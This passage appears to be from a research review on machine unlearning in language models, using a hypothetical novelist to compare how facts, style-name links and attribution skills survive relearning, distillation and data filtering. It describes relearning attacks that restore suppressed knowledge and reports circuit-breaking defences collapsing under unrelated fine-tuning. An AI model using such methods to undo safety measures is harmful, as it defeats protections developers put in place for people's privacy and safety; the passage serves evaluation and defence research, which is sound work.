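| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

MCU did very little for RMU alone. CIR made the largest difference, and adding MCU to it reduced the gain from relearning from 17.0 points to 5.7. About half of that reduction is due to the model with MCU starting 5.7 points higher. The version without MCU started below the 25% expected from guessing, so some of its gain may just have been a return to guessing. Even so, the model with both CIR and MCU had the lowest accuracy after relearning in the table, 31.6%, and kept almost all of its general knowledge.

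When Xiao and colleagues instead removed the same number of random directions, accuracy after relearning was 37.6%, about the same as without MCU. This supports their view that the dominant components matter.

This account suggests that if unlearning hides the link between Kesby's style and name by changing components the model uses for prose and bylines in general, training on any novelist's signed prose would tend to reverse those changes and could bring the link back.

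### Why the test is different for a skill

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test doesn't cover capabilities such as coding, because it is hard to split a skill into parts that reveal nothing about each other. A model can't infer Kesby's birthplace from Ann Tolliver's, but practice at distinguishing Tolliver's prose from other people's is also practice at distinguishing Kesby's. The definition of removal doesn't apply to skills either, because a fact such as the name on Kesby's novels could have been different, while there is no alternative answer to how to compare two texts.

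A high recovery score after retraining isn't clear evidence that a skill was only suppressed, because the retraining can also teach the skill. Suppose a model picks the right author out of five 75% of the time, and 22% of the time after a developer tries to remove the skill. Guessing would score 20%. A tester then trains the model on 2,000 labelled examples, and it scores 70% on writers who weren't in them. By the formula for facts, it has recovered (70 − 22) ÷ (75 − 22), or 91%, of what it lost. But suppose a control that never had the skill also starts at 22% and reaches 65% after the same training. The new examples alone were then enough for 43 of the 48 points the first model gained.

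The final scores hardly differ, but the cost of reaching them might. The tester can count the examples that each model needs to reach some target, say 65%, and calculate

cost ratio = examples the control needs ÷ examples the unlearned model needs.

If the unlearned model reaches the target performance with 100 examples and the control needs 2,000, the ratio is 20, and the unlearned model's weights probably still held most of the skill before retraining. If both need about 2,000, the ratio is near 1, as expected if the skill had been removed.

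Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, made this kind of comparison with two other skills. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the first model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the two behaved almost identically, so by any test of behaviour the first model had unlearned Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean text, the first learned the language much faster than the oracle. The same happened with arithmetic, where the oracle had learned addition and subtraction but not multiplication or division. They tried several learning rates and used the most successful attack, as a real attacker would.

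A model can therefore behave exactly as the retraining standard requires while its weights still hold the skill. Whoever sets the standard has to decide whether it also covers how the model responds to further training.

The experiment would be difficult to repeat for attribution. Lee and colleagues could leave Korean out of the training data, but an oracle for attribution would need text that gives no practice at picking up a writer's habits, and nearly all text gives some. Researchers could try training a small model on single sentences in random order, so that it had little chance to compare writers. But it would also be bad at following a plot or an argument, and if it then learned attribution slowly, that weakness might be the reason. A model with random weights would be a worse control, since it would have to learn English first. Either control would probably learn attribution too slowly,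 so comparing the unlearned model with it would exaggerate how much of the skill had survived.

The ratio can also be too low. Deeb and Roger warn that some methods deliberately make fine-tuning slower, so slow relearning doesn't prove removal. The tester could check for this by teaching both models an unrelated skill. If the unlearned model learns that slowly too, its weights have become harder to train in general.

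### Facts, links and skills compared

The table applies this reasoning to Kesby. Nobody appears to have run these tests on authorship, so the entries are predictions.

| Case | Further training on other authors | Further training on Kesby's signed prose | Evidence of suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about her forgotten | Restores them only if the weights still hold them | Teaches any facts that the text states | Facts absent from the new text return |
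| Style-name link forgotten | Restores it only if the weights still hold it | Teaches the link anew | The model names her without new training on her prose |
| Attribution skill suppressed | Restores it quickly, for every author | Restores some of it, and strengthens her link | Relearning costs much less than for a control |
| Attribution skill removed | Teaches it slowly, for every author | Teaches her link but little of the general skill | None: relearning costs about as much as for a control |

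The link between an author's style and her name behaves like a fact in this test. Training on signed prose by other novelists can make a model better at recognizing style, but it can't teach the model which name goes with Kesby's style. If the model starts to name her as the author of new unsigned stories, it probably already had the link. The tester still needs a control model that was never trained on her novels. A model that knows Kesby sets her books in fishing ports might guess her name from the content once it gets better at attribution in general, without having linked her name to her style.

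The link may be easier to restore when a model's representations of authors overlap. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, found that a model's representations of different people or things can overlap, so that unlearning one damages another. They warn that simply restoring the damaged one can also revive the one the developer had to remove. If forgetting Kesby made a model worse at recognising Tolliver, a developer who repaired the damage by training it on Tolliver's novels might also restore its knowledge of Kesby.

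Training on Kesby's own signed novels can't settle whether the link survived, because the novels would create that link in any model trained on them. Training on two of the novels and testing on passages from the other two doesn't solve this. A good held-out test needs parts that reveal nothing about each other, and an author's books share the habits that make attribution possible. The speed of learning could still be informative. If the unlearned model needs only two chapters to learn the link and the control needs two novels, some of the link survived.

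### Who can run the attack

A relearning attack changes the model's weights, so the attacker needs a copy of the weights or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model. Hu and colleagues consider both cases. Matching is much easier for an attacker who already suspects Kesby, because it needs only a prompt.

Relearning is more useful to an attacker who doesn't suspect a particular author. If training on a few novelists' signed prose undoes suppression in general, it could restore the links for every author the developer had made the model forget. The attacker wouldn't need to know who those forgotten authors were or own any of their books.

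Relearning could also happen without an attacker. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence called circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on hazardous text. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the hazardous subject quickly made the defence ineffective. A publisher that fine-tuned an open model to edit fiction might unknowingly restore forgotten facts about authors in the same way.

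### Distillation after unlearning

Lee and colleagues also found a way to make forgetting last longer. In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to copy another model's output probabilities. When a student with random weights copied the oracle, it later learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. They then replaced the oracle with models that had unlearned Korean by gradient difference, by RMU, or by MaxEnt, which makes the model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. These students relearned Korean far more slowly than the models they had copied, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen any Korean. An ability that the copied model still has but no longer shows in its outputs mostly doesn't reach the student.

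Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they developed a cheaper version, UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets its size, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to replace. A larger α makes the result more robust and the repair more costly. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the computation, and only 0.01% of the training data needed labels.

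Those results come from very small models. On Gemma-2-2B and WMDP, UNDO made relearning slower but lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and some other methods balanced robustness and general knowledge about as well. Lee and colleagues think they distilled on too little text, equal to 0.015% of Gemma's original training data. The quality of the unlearning also matters. RMU worked less well in the arithmetic test, where it had already reduced accuracy on addition and subtraction to 62%, compared with 80% for MaxEnt.

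Distillation looks promising for removing the link between an author's style and her name. If the unlearned model no longer names Kesby or writes like her when given her name, a student trained on its outputs has little to learn the link from. But the attribution skill also shows in a model's ordinary predictions, so a student that copies those would probably learn the skill too.

### Filtering the training data

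The most reliable way to keep something out of a model's weights is never to train on it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and removed text on hazardous biology from the data. Their stronger filter dropped any document with at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training data. The weaker filter, used in the last stage of training, dropped such documents only if a classifier also flagged them. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the training computation, and neither filter noticeably harmed unrelated abilities.

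The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text on the hazardous subject. O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier defences usually fail within a few hundred steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia didn't restore the knowledge either, as one would expect if the models had never learned it.

A developer could filter Kesby's work out of the training data by searching for her name. This would find her signed novels, most reviews, and any quotations attributed to her. It might miss an unsigned copy of a chapter, but text without her name can do little to teach a model to link her style to her name. The filter would only help with models trained after her request, and it would also remove pages that mention her in passing.

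Filtered models could probably be taught about Kesby in far fewer than 10,000 steps. A field of biology contains a vast number of facts, while a model might need only a few chapters to learn that one set of habits belongs to one name. Filtering isn't an option for the attribution skill, since models can learn it from nearly all text.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions well when given a passage that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, but no combination of defences held up against fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.
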